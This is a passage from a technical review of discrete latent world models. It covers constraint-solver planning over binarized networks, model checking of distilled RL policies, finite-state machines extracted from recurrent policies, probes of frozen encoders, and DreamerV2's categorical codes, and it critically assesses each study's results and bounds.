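They trained a network for each problem size on 180,000 transitions and tested it on another 20,000. They then ran the SAT-based and integer-programming versions on 27 planning problems, with a limit of one hour per problem on a laptop. The average times in the table count an unfinished run as an hour.

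| Domain | Size | Steps in plan | Error on test data | Average time, SAT | Average time, integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | mazes of 9 to 25 cells | 4–10 | 0% | 529 s | 1,283 s |
| Inventory control | demand cycles of length 2 or 4 | 5–8 | 0.02–0.34% | 55 s | 0.5 s |
| System administration | 4 or 5 computers | 2–4 | 1.0–3.0% | 1,627 s | 3,006 s |
| Cellda | maze of 16 cells | 8–12 | 0.65% | 344 s | 285 s |

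The SAT version found a plan for all 27 problems and proved 25 of the plans optimal for the learned model. The integer version found plans for 20 and proved 19 optimal. It was faster than the SAT version on the easy problems and slower on the hard ones.

These times are long for such small worlds. In the largest maze, the agent has five choices (four directions or staying put) in each of 25 places, so an ordinary search would need at most 125 runs of the network. The SAT version took 36 minutes on the longest problem in that maze. Compiling the network makes more sense when there are too many states or combinations of actions to list, or when the user needs a proof. *Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Networks Benchmarks for MaxSAT Evaluation 2021* (2021) provides planning problems of this kind for solver developers to use as tests.

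A plan that is correct for the learned network can fail in the real environment, so Say and Sanner also ran each plan in the simulator. If it failed, they added a constraint forbidding that exact sequence of actions and solved the problem again. With this check, the SAT version solved 23 of the 27 problems within the hour. All four failures were in system administration, where the task is to keep a network of computers running with as few reboots as possible. In one of them, the solver produced at least six three-step plans, all of which failed. The learned network for that problem had the highest test error, 3%. If a model error lets a computer keep running without a reboot, plans that rely on the error appear to need fewer reboots, so the solver selects them, and forbidding one still leaves its close variants.

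The simulator can't correct the opposite mistake, where the network wrongly predicts that a useful action has no effect. The solver may then prove that no plan exists, which leaves nothing to run in the simulator.

The same constraints could help a person inspect the dynamics, although Say and Sanner use them only for planning. For example, one could use the solver to search for a state and action in which "has key" is 1 before the action and 0 after it. If the solver proves that none exist, this shows, without anyone reading the network, that the learned model never makes the agent lose the key. If the solver finds an example, a person has to check that the state is possible, because the solver searches every combination of bits.

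Constraint solvers can also plan over continuous states. HD-MILP-Plan, an earlier planner that Say and Sanner's work builds on, translates an ordinary network with continuous states into a mixed-integer program and also finds plans that are optimal for the learned model. It can't handle discrete state variables, so the two systems suit different problems, and the results don't show that bits make constraint planning easier on the same task.

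### Checking a trained policy

Say and Sanner's networks predict a single outcome for each action. But many environments are random, and a user may want to know how likely a trained controller is to fail. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) use a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a finite system meets a stated condition. The conditions are formulas of temporal logic, which describe the order of events. For example, "¬unsafe U goal" means the system stays out of unsafe states until it reaches a goal state.

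A model checker needs a list of states and the probability of each transition. In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, each state is four real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, and the transition rule is treated as unknown. In their VAE-MDP method, Delgrange and colleagues run a trained policy in the simulator and use the recorded steps to train a variational autoencoder that converts each state to between 9 and 16 bits. They also learn transition probabilities and rewards for the codes, and a simplified copy of the policy that receives only the bits. The result is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The guarantees apply to the simplified policy, so the user has to deploy that one.

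Some bits have fixed meanings. The user supplies a function that labels real states, such as "unsafe" when the pole leans too far, and the encoder copies the labels into reserved bits. Training determines only the remaining bits. The reserved bits are therefore always correct for an encoded state, though the model can still mispredict them for the next state.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition of a faithful model forbids different states from sharing a code, but sharing is unavoidable with infinitely many states and a few thousand codes. Delgrange and colleagues instead require states with the same code to behave alike. Ideally, any two such states would be bisimilar, meaning that they have the same labels and rewards, and that each action is equally likely to lead from either one to any given group of bisimilar states. Learned codes satisfy this only approximately, so the user needs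 to know how large the errors can be.

### A bound on the error

Delgrange and colleagues measure two losses, both averaged over the states that the simplified policy visits in the long run. The reward loss L_R is the difference between the real reward and the latent model's reward. The transition loss L_P compares the latent model's predicted distribution over the next code with the distribution obtained by acting in the real environment and encoding the result. The loss for each state and action is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of codes. It is 0 if the distributions agree and 1 if they have no code in common.

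Let V be the expected total reward in the real environment after a given state and action, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Let V̄ be the corresponding value in the latent model. Then

average |V − V̄| ≤ (L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ)

The constant K limits how much the latent values can matter. It is at most the largest latent reward divided by 1 − γ. For the probability of reaching a labelled state, with an arrival after t steps again multiplied by γᵗ, the bound is simpler:

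average |V − V̄| ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ)

The formula has this form because each step of a rollout can add an error of about L_P, and the discounted sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … equals γ/(1 − γ).

Nobody can compute L_P exactly without knowing the real transition probabilities, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it. They run the simplified policy for T steps, note the probability that the latent model gave to each code that actually came next, and average 1 minus that probability. If the model gave the next code a probability of 0.7, that step contributes 0.3. A standard result on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many steps are enough. For both estimates to be within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ,

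T ≥ ln(4/δ)/(2ε²)

Delgrange and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps.

The estimate can be much too high. Suppose an action leads to one of two codes with equal probability and the latent model predicts this perfectly. The true loss is 0, but the model assigns probability 0.5 to whichever code comes next, so the estimate is 0.5. Dividing a continuous environment into codes creates this kind of randomness even where the physics is deterministic, because states with the same code can move to different codes.

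### Results of the checks

In tests on five standard control tasks, the simplified policies eventually did about as well as the originals, but the first method was difficult to train. Its encoder tended to collapse unless the researchers added extra terms to the loss and replayed rare states more often. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) replaced this method with WAE-MDP, which minimizes the losses in the bound more directly. WAE-MDP didn't need those measures and produced simplified policies up to ten times faster.

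WAE-MDP also corrected the way the model predicts random outcomes. Suppose the first bit means "goal" and the second means "unsafe", and an action leads to 100 half the time and to 010 and 011 a quarter of the time each. Each of the first two bits is on half the time, so a predictor that treats the bits as independent gives a probability of ¼ to states that are both goal and unsafe, and ¼ to states that are neither, although neither kind ever occurs. WAE-MDP predicts each bit from the ones before it, so it can learn that the second bit is off when the first is on. The deterministic puzzles in earlier sections don't have this problem, because the current state and the action fix every bit of the next state.

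Delgrange and colleagues then computed how likely each simplified policy was to fail before the end of an episode. Failure meant, for example, reaching an unsafe angle in CartPole or not reaching the top of the hill in MountainCar. The table's error limit is the second bound for γ = 0.99, which multiplies the transition loss by 99. The last column compares the average discounted return in the real environment with the return computed from the latent model.

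| Task | Bits | Estimated limit on transition loss | Limit on error in failure value | Computed failure value | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.7 |
| MountainCar | 10 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Acrobot | 13 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| LunarLander | 14 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 13 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.3 |

A failure value lies between 0 and 1, so its error can never exceed 1, and error limits of 13 to 64 guarantee nothing further. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.1, the transition loss would have to be about 0.001, over a hundred times lower than the best result in the table. Measuring a loss that small to within 0.0005 would take more than 13 million steps.

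The models may still be much better than these limits suggest, since the loss estimates are pessimistic. The theory scales rewards so that a discounted return lies between −50 and 50, and on that scale the differences in return are fairly small. But a close match in returns doesn't test the failure values directly. Discounting also makes those values hard to interpret, because a failure that is certain to happen after 100 steps has a value of only 0.37. The CartPole result of 0.032 therefore doesn't mean that the pole falls in 3% of episodes. The bound is also an average over visited states, so it allows large errors in rarely visited states, which may be the dangerous ones.

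The experiments show that model checking is practical when the state has 9 to 14 bits. The checker can store a number for each of up to 16,384 codes and update these numbers repeatedly until they converge. It couldn't list all the codes for a 400-bit state like DeepCubeAI's.

The group's later paper, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), divides a large grid with moving obstacles into rooms and trains a policy for each exit of each room. The policies work on latent states from the start, so they don't have to be simplified after training. A planner then chooses a route using the estimated success probabilities. If these were independent, a route through five rooms with a 97% success rate each (86% overall) would be better than one through three rooms with 90% each (73%). The chance of success in a room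 also depends on where the agent enters it, so the method has to estimate that entry point too. A standard reinforcement learning agent never learned to reach the distant target, even with extra rewards to guide it, while the combined controller usually succeeded. Its success rates were close to the model's predictions, which is more useful evidence of accuracy than the earlier bounds. More recently, *Deep SPI*, by Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, uses world models to improve policies safely. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites it.

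### Goals written as logic programs

Latplan and DeepCubeAI need a picture of one complete goal state. *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) presents a system that lets the user describe a set of acceptable states instead. The system has the exact rules of each puzzle and receives the state as symbols, so it doesn't learn a world model.

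For the Rubik's Cube, the basic statements, or atoms, have the form at_idx(red, 12), meaning that the sticker at position 12 is red. A complete configuration of the cube has 54 atoms. A goal is any set of atoms, and it denotes all the configurations in which those atoms are true. For example, nine atoms can describe a white face and leave the rest of the cube unspecified. Adding atoms makes the set of configurations smaller, and an empty goal includes every configuration.

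The search needs a heuristic that works for such goals. To train one, the program starts from a random position, makes random moves, lists the atoms that are true at the end and deletes a random selection of them. The network learns to estimate the number of moves from the starting position to the nearest position that satisfies the remaining atoms. Each sticker in the goal has one of seven values, either one of the six colours or "unspecified".

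Listing atoms by hand would be tedious for a goal such as "every face has a cross", so users write rules in a logic programming language. Under one rule, a face has a cross of a given colour if all four edge pieces show that colour on that face. Other rules describe the pieces of the cube and exclude some impossible arrangements. The solver clingo finds a set of atoms that is consistent with the rules and meets the goal, and the program removes any atoms that aren't needed to meet the goal. A* search then looks for a path to a position that satisfies the remaining atoms.

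Rules that contain "not" need an extra check. Suppose the goal is "no box touches a wall". The solver treats unlisted atoms as false, but the search can make them true, so it may stop in a position with a box against the wall. The program therefore tests the final position against the original rules. If the test fails, it gets a larger set of atoms from the solver and searches again.

Agostinelli and colleagues tried five cube goals from 100 starting positions each, and the system reached the goal every time, although the network had not been trained on these patterns specifically. Making a matching cross on all six faces took 13.1 moves on average, compared with 24.4 for solving the cube. A solved cube also has six crosses, so the heuristic was evidently guiding the search to closer positions that met the goal. Searches for two more complicated patterns averaged 241 and 374 seconds, compared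 with 4 seconds for the solved cube. The program had to try about 28 and 43 sets of atoms for these goals, probably because many sets described positions that no sequence of turns can reach. In Sokoban, the system arranged the boxes into one large block in 88% of levels, and some of the failures were in levels without enough room.

Agostinelli's DeepXube package includes this way of stating goals. A programmer describes a state by assigning values to all the variables and a goal by assigning values to some of them, and can define further predicates from these. The package can also pass a problem to a PDDL planner for comparison if the programmer writes the conversion.

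One could train the same kind of heuristic on DeepCubeAI's 400 learned bits by leaving some of the goal's bits unspecified. The formula "bit 12 is on and bit 40 is off" would then describe an exact set of codes. But nobody could tell whether that set contained the cubes with a white face, and describing the set we want might take a very long formula. The rule for a cross is short because its author knows where each sticker is and what "red" means.

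### Tying a rule to a real hazard

Suppose a user wants a plan that never enters a hazardous cell. Such a rule is easy to state in Cellda and in Delgrange and colleagues' models because someone wrote code that computes the relevant variable from the true state. If a robot has only camera images, someone has to train a classifier to recognise the hazard. Its output can go into a reserved bit, but the bit is only as reliable as the classifier, and the predictor also has to predict that bit correctly for future states.

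Planning can make errors in this bit more harmful than their average rate suggests. If a hazard blocks the shortest route and the classifier misses it, the shortest plan in the model goes through the hazard, and the solver will correctly prove that this plan obeys the rule. Latplan's planner used impossible states as shortcuts for the same reason. A test on random states can therefore underestimate how often the chosen plans are unsafe.

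The code must also represent the hazard. If the encoder gives a safe state and a hazardous one the same bits, no formula over those bits can distinguish them, whatever solver is used. A decoder or a penalty against collapse makes this less likely, but it can still happen, especially when the hazard is a small part of the image. A reserved bit prevents it when the classifier labels both states correctly.

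A program can also encode each new observation and compare it with the prediction, as PPGS does with its continuous states. This detects a wrong prediction only after the agent has acted on it. In a puzzle, the program can usually plan again from the new state, but if the prediction was wrong about the hazard, the agent may already be in it.

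## Reading discrete states: machines extracted from policies and probes on frozen models

Solvers and model checkers can use bits that nobody understands. To find out whether discrete states also help people, some researchers have converted the continuous states of trained networks into symbols and tried to read the result. The most developed work of this kind is on policies, the networks that choose an agent's actions, rather than on world models.

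### Turning a policy's memory into a machine

Many policies are recurrent networks. At each step, the network combines the current observation with a memory vector from the previous step, then outputs an action and an updated memory. The memory consists of real numbers, so it is hard to tell what it records. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a policy into a finite-state machine in five steps:

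1. Train the policy as usual, run it, and record its memory vectors and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the memory vectors and one on the features. Each has a bottleneck whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1. These are the quantized bottleneck networks.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that memory and features have to pass through the bottlenecks. If the score drops, fine-tune the network to match the original's action probabilities.
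4. Run the discretised policy and list every memory code, observation code and transition that occurs.
5. Merge equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

Training uses the straight-through estimator. The usual squashing function, tanh, is steep around 0, which makes the middle value hard to learn. Koul and colleagues instead use 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around 0.

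The result is a Moore machine, a finite set of states, each with one output (here an action), in which the current state and observation determine the next state. It describes how the agent reacts to what it observes. It is not a world model because it doesn't describe how the environment works, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently.

### A three-state example

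One of the test tasks is to read a string of 0s and 1s and accept it only if it consists of "10" repeated any number of times. The policy should accept 1010 and reject 100. A network with 10 memory units learned this perfectly. A bottleneck of 16 three-valued units allows about 43 million codes, but only 14 occurred, and minimisation reduced them to three:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
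|---|---|---|---|
| A: every "10" so far is complete | accept | C | B |
| B: a 1 is waiting for its 0 | reject | A | C |
| C: the pattern is broken | reject | C | C |

Suppose the network has two codes for A (one before the first symbol and one after "10") and two codes for C. The minimisation algorithm first groups the codes by output, which puts both A codes in an accepting group and B and both C codes in a rejecting group. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same input. Input 0 takes B to the accepting group but leaves the C codes in the rejecting group, so B gets its own group. No input separates the two A codes or the two C codes, so each pair becomes one state. Minimisation can remove the duplicate codes that unstable symbols cause, but it needs a complete list of the codes first.

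### State counts and scores

This task is one of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set. With 16-unit bottlenecks, the machines extracted for the seven grammars had between 14 and 518 states before minimisation and between 2 and 11 after it. Six matched the known smallest machine for their grammar and were 100% accurate. The seventh was for the grammar that accepts strings in which the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by a multiple of three. Three states are enough for this grammar, but the extracted machine had 11 and was 99% accurate.

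Small errors can prevent most of the merging. On another grammar, an 8-unit bottleneck reduced accuracy to 96%, and minimisation left 115 states where four would be enough.

Koul and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which the agent has to name a hidden mode. One version requires only the current observation, another requires only counting steps, and a third requires both. The method recovered the exact smallest machine in 11 of 12 trials, and the machine's structure shows which kind of memory the policy uses. The machine for the counting task, for example, has a single observation symbol, so observations can't affect the actions.

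For six Atari games, the table gives the range over four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | States before | States after | Observation symbols after | Original score | Score of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 773 | 377–423 |
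| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The scores fell in Breakout and Space Invaders because the autoencoders reproduced some rare situations badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the discretised policy never does.

In the three-state Pong machine, each state stands for one action, and each observation symbol leads to the same state whatever the current state is. Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy doesn't use its memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the policy plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen. These findings are informative, and the fixed sequence in Bowling is not obvious from watching the agent play. But the Pong machine amounts to about ten rules of the form "on symbol 7, move up", and nobody has established what symbol 7 stands for, which Koul and colleagues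 leave to future work.

### What minimisation hides

Danesh, Koul, Fern and colleagues (2020) later re-examined the method in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* and found individual states in the minimised machines very difficult to understand. For instance, a single state of the Pong machine combined game situations that a person would see as unrelated.

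Minimisation can even make a simple policy look complicated. A decision point is a state from which different observations lead to different next states. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states in a straight line, with no decision points. After minimisation it had 19 states, all of them decision points.

Suppose a policy always plays left, left, right, left, right, right, and sees a different screen at every step. Its full machine is a line of six states. The minimisation algorithm was designed for incomplete tables, so it can merge two states unless a recorded transition forbids it. Since no screen occurs twice, no transition prevents it from merging all the "left" states into one and all the "right" states into another. The resulting machine has two states and appears to choose between them based on the screen, although the original policy played a fixed sequence.

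Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only the diagram. They replace each unbranched run of states with a single arrow, unroll loops that the agent passes through only once, and combine parallel arrows. For each decision point that remains, they compute which pixels account for the difference between two observations that lead to different branches. Finally, they test whether the decision matters by removing a branch, sending the agent down the most common branch instead, and playing the game again. If the agent still scores about as well, they leave the branch out.

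In Pong, this left one decision point, which the agent reached once per point played. The ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate routine for each instead of tracking the ball. The pixel analysis alone would have suggested tracking, because it highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. Removing all but one routine left the perfect score of 21 unchanged. Every decision point in all seven Atari games tested could likewise be reduced to one routine without changing the score, including those in a Ms. Pac-Man machine with 34 of them. All the policies could play a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen input.

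One paper therefore describes a Pong policy that needs only the current screen, while the other describes one that doesn't need the screen. They can both be right because these versions of the games are deterministic. If the agent sees the same sequence of screens in every game, either the current screen or the step number is enough to determine the next action. A small machine that scores as well as the policy may therefore not be the only correct explanation of it.

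The method gave its clearest explanations on two simple control tasks. A pruned machine for CartPole had four states and two decision points and kept the maximum score of 500. It pushes the cart right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold and left otherwise. This rule is readable partly because the inputs were already named quantities such as angle and velocity. In LunarLander, a harder task with more randomness, pruning reduced one machine from 195 decision points to only 184. In randomised Atari games, different episodes produced largely different sets of states. Danesh and colleagues did not test whether other people could understand the diagrams, so the evidence that they are understandable comes from the researchers' own reading.

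*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the more general objection that although the original agent acts like the reduced machine, "it is not internally behaving this way". Extraction can still be useful when the machine replaces the network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses quantized bottlenecks to extract a finite controller that a program can check against a temporal logic formula. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) builds its machines from a network's outputs on chosen input sequences, so the states summarise the network's behaviour and need not match anything inside it.

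### Symbols from a frozen video model

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fits symbols to a frozen V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained to predict the latent vectors of hidden parts of a clip. V-JEPA 2 has no decoder, so a person can't inspect its latent states as pictures.

Liu worries that when a language model describes an encoder's latent state well, the description may owe more to the language model than to the encoder. Liu therefore freezes the encoder and trains only a small quantiser, without labels or text, and argues that any link between the quantiser's symbols and the physical world must then come from the encoder.

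The encoder turns each 16-frame clip into 1,568 vectors. A linear layer shortens each vector, and the quantiser replaces it with the nearest of eight codebook entries. The most common entry becomes the symbol for the whole video. Liu compared pairs of human actions as stand-ins for three physical variables, using about ten videos of each action. The table's last column gives the result of Fisher's exact test, counting each video once and assuming ten videos per action.

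| Variable | Symbols for first action | Symbols for second action | Reported p-value | p-value per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp angle | archery: all entry 5 | bowling: 90% entry 5, 10% entry 4 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Object geometry | high jump: all entry 5 | kite flying: 90% entry 5, 10% entry 4 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Motion over time | archery: all entry 5 | marching: 70% entry 5, 20% entry 4, 10% entry 3 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.21 |

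Each action has ten videos, so 10% is one video, and the grasp-angle result depends on a single bowling clip. A chi-squared test gives the reported p-value of 0.0001 if each video is counted as sixteen independent ones. Liu acknowledges that the observations are not independent and that the effective sample is closer to nine or ten videos per action, but still treats the results as significant.

Liu also reports two measures of how much the symbols differ between actions, mutual information and Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two groups of equal size these are the same quantity, and the published divergences (0.190 and 0.343) are the square roots of the published mutual information values (0.036 and 0.117), so the divergences add no independent support for the result.

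The main control, feeding random noise through the system, produced no association between symbols and conditions. This shows little about whether ten archery videos differ from ten bowling videos by more than chance. Shuffling the action labels would test that, but Liu leaves it to future work. A stability check gave the same symbol in all 20 passes of the same video, but as Liu notes, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input.

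Even a reliable difference would not establish what the symbols represent. Freezing the encoder and withholding labels prevent the quantiser from learning the action names, but archery took place outdoors and bowling indoors, so the symbols could reflect the background. An untrained encoder might also separate the two, and Liu did not test one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require checks that the structure found is not a trivial consequence of the data or task, and this experiment lacks them. Liu's design choices also affected the outcome. An earlier version, which averaged the vectors within each frame, showed no significant difference for grasp angle (p = 0.357), and the quantiser collapsed in two of the three settings Liu tried. The experiment shows that one can attach a quantiser to V-JEPA 2, but not that the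 encoder contains symbols for physical variables.

### Discretising during training or afterwards

V-JEPA 2 doesn't use Liu's symbols, so deleting the codebook would not change its predictions. The symbols can describe the model but can't explain how it computes anything. Koul and colleagues also discretise after training, but they put the codes back into the network, so every action depends on them. The change in score then shows how much behaviour the codes fail to preserve. In Breakout, the score fell by nearly half.

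In Latplan and DeepCubeAI, the predictor's only inputs are the learned bits and the action, so the bits must contain all the state information the prediction uses. Training with discrete codes from the start can be harder, though. Koul and colleagues could not train a good Atari policy with discrete memory from scratch, so they started from one with continuous memory.

*Codebook Features* (2023) trained a transformer with codebooks in its layers to model sequences from a finite-state machine. The transformer learned to assign a code to each of the machine's states, and activating chosen codes changed its behaviour in the expected way. This is good evidence that a code can be both readable and used by the network, but the transformer was a sequence model, not an agent's world model.

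A network trained with discrete codes may not use them. *CALR* (2026) examined a question-answering system trained to produce discrete codes as intermediate reasoning. Its accuracy was about 0.53 with the codes intact, 0.52 with them randomised and 0.51 with them deleted, but it fell to 0.01 when the question was hidden from the part that writes the answer. The system had learned to answer directly from the question, so a person reading its codes would have learned almost nothing about how it reached its answers.

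### Changing a code to see what it does

Unlike probes, experiments that change a latent state and observe the effect can detect this kind of bypass. A probe may find information in a state even if the model doesn't use it, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing single codes in a world model. Zhang compared IRIS, which represents each Atari screen as 16 codebook entries, with DIAMOND, a continuous model that generates images. The discrete model was not clearly easier to probe. In Breakout, linear probes explained 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position for IRIS and 81% for DIAMOND. The probes failed on raw pixels, an untrained model and shuffled labels, so these scores reflect something the models learned. For the paddle's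 position, however, probes on raw pixels also worked almost perfectly, so good scores there are not evidence of learned structure.

Zhang then replaced IRIS's 16 entries one at a time with zeros, an average vector or a random codebook entry. All three methods gave similar rankings of which entries mattered. The most important entry was in the corner of the screen with the score and some of the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted entries. This shows which part of the screen the predictor depends on, but not what a given codebook entry means. Testing that would require inserting a chosen entry and checking whether the predicted game changed as expected.

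Interventions on discrete codes have to replace one code directly with another. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found that gradual changes to a codebook model's latent vector had almost no effect, because the model rounded the altered vector to the nearest codebook entry, which was often the original one.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction to a world model's state lasts. Two of their models, DreamerV3 and STORM, use categorical codes. At one step, the researchers replaced the scores from which the model samples its whole code with scores computed from the real next image, then let the model continue on its own. In one STORM test on a platform game, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared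 with 61.3% without the correction. Methods that had to work out the correction without seeing the right answer gave small and inconsistent gains.

They also traced where the lasting effect was stored. In DreamerV3, most of the effect remained when they restored the discrete code to its uncorrected value one step later, but it disappeared when they restored the recurrent state, a continuous vector that the model carries alongside the code. Someone reading only DreamerV3's discrete codes would therefore miss much of what determines its later predictions. In STORM, both the code and the stored history carried the effect.

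No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have flipped individual bits in a Boolean world model to find out what they do. The experiment would be simple to run on the 8-puzzle by flipping one of the 64 bits, running the predictor, and using a decoder or probe to see which tiles change. The result might be hard to interpret, because a single flip can produce a code that matches no real position, and a property such as a tile's location may depend on several bits together. *Compact but Moving* (2026) notes that in neural networks generally, meaningful variables may be spread over many coordinates.

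There also appears to be no published test of whether people understand a world model better when its states are discrete. Such tests exist for other kinds of explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's method, they predicted significantly more accurately than with no explanation, and about as accurately as with explanations written by human experts. A similar test for a Boolean world model could show participants a state's bits and an action, and ask them to predict which bits would change and which tile would move. A second group would need to do the same task with a continuous model of the same puzzle, since people might learn to predict the tiles from the pictures alone.

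## Discrete against continuous codes in reinforcement learning agents

DreamerV2 is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from reward by trial and error. It uses its latent states only as inputs and training targets for neural networks. It never tests whether two latent states are equal or passes them to a search program or a solver, so exact comparison and logical formulas are no use to it. Its scores still rose with a categorical code, but it is harder to establish whether discreteness itself caused the rise.

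### DreamerV2's categorical code

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) trained a separate agent for each of 55 Atari games. Each agent's state consists of a continuous recurrent vector h, which summarises the past, and a code z made of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Written as one-hot vectors and joined, these variables form a string of 1,024 bits, of which exactly 32 are on. The code has 32³² possible values, as many as 160 unrestricted bits.

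At each step, the agent updates h from the previous h, z and action. An encoder then computes probabilities q for the new z from h and the current image, while a predictor computes probabilities p from h alone. During training, the agent draws z from q, and a decoder reconstructs the image from h and z. A random draw blocks gradients as a threshold does, so DreamerV2 uses the straight-through estimator.

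The predictor learns by reducing the KL divergence between q and p. This moves the predictor towards the encoder, but also the encoder towards the predictor, which is harmful while the predictor is still poor. DreamerV2 therefore puts a weight of 0.8 on improving the predictor and 0.2 on adjusting the encoder, which Hafner and colleagues call KL balancing. DeepCubeAI's prediction loss has the same two terms but weights them equally.

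The agent learns to play from 15-step rollouts, drawing each z from p without needing images. One network chooses the actions and another estimates future reward. Over 200 million steps of a game, the agent trained on 468 billion predicted states, about 10,000 times the number of real observations it received.

To test the categorical code, Hafner and colleagues replaced its variables with Gaussian ones, like those in the first Dreamer. The categorical version scored higher in 42 games and lower in 8, and the two were within 5% of each other in the remaining 5. The table compares this change with two others. The median is on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional player. The last column divides each score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and averages over the games.

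| Version of DreamerV2 | Median score | Average share of world record |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian latents | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| No KL balancing | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| No training signal from image reconstruction | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The categorical code clearly helped, but KL balancing made a slightly larger difference. Hafner and colleagues write that they don't know why the code helps, and they offer four possible reasons:

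- A categorical prediction can give high probability to several different next states, while a single Gaussian has only one peak.
- The code is sparse, with 32 of 1,024 bits on, which may help the networks generalise.
- The straight-through estimator leaves out a term that would otherwise scale the gradient, so gradients may be less likely to explode or vanish.
- Atari games change abruptly, for example when the player enters a new room or an enemy disappears, and discrete variables may suit such changes.

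The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, because replacing the code changed the shape of the predictions, the sparsity and the method of computing gradients all at the same time.

### What later Dreamers kept

DreamerV3, which first appeared in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and then in *Nature* in 2025, kept the categorical code. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3's state as a deterministic recurrent part plus discrete categorical variables, the same division as in DreamerV2. DreamerV3 also kept KL balancing and made two additions. The first, called free bits, replaces the KL term with max(1, KL), so training stops reducing the divergence once it is below 1. The second mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every set of probabilities. With 32 values, each then has a probability of at least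 0.0003, so an unexpected value can't produce an infinite penalty.

The code still needs a good training signal. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) removed DreamerV3's decoder, and the resulting agent scored 3.2% in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Adding a network trained to predict a continuous summary of the next image from the recurrent state raised the score to 16.2%, about the same as the original DreamerV3's 14.5%. Both agents without a decoder had a categorical code, but only the one that also had a continuous target to predict learned a useful code.

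*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the newest Dreamer, which has no categorical code. It compresses video frames into vectors of real numbers between −1 and 1, and a large transformer learns to predict the next vectors by removing noise from them. *CausalDreamer* (2026) builds on a model that follows the same approach. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Its success shows that a strong agent can do without a discrete code, but not that continuous latents are better, because Dreamer 4 also differs from DreamerV3 in its network, training objective and data.

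### The same information in two forms

Meyer, White and Machado (2023) knew of only one earlier direct comparison of discrete and continuous codes in reinforcement learning, the ablation in DreamerV2. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, they ran more controlled tests in three small grid worlds, which the agent sees as images. In the "empty" world, the agent walks to a green square. In "crossing" it has to find a gap in a wall, and in "door key" it has to pick up a key and open a door. The two harder worlds, "crossing" and "door key", replace 10% of the agent's actions with a different, random one.

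Meyer and colleagues compared three kinds of autoencoder. An ordinary one produces a dense vector of real numbers, and a second kind produces a vector of real numbers that are mostly zero. The third, a VQ-VAE, encodes its input as entries from a codebook, each represented by a one-hot vector. They trained each autoencoder, froze it, and trained a small predictor on its codes, using a million transitions from random walks.

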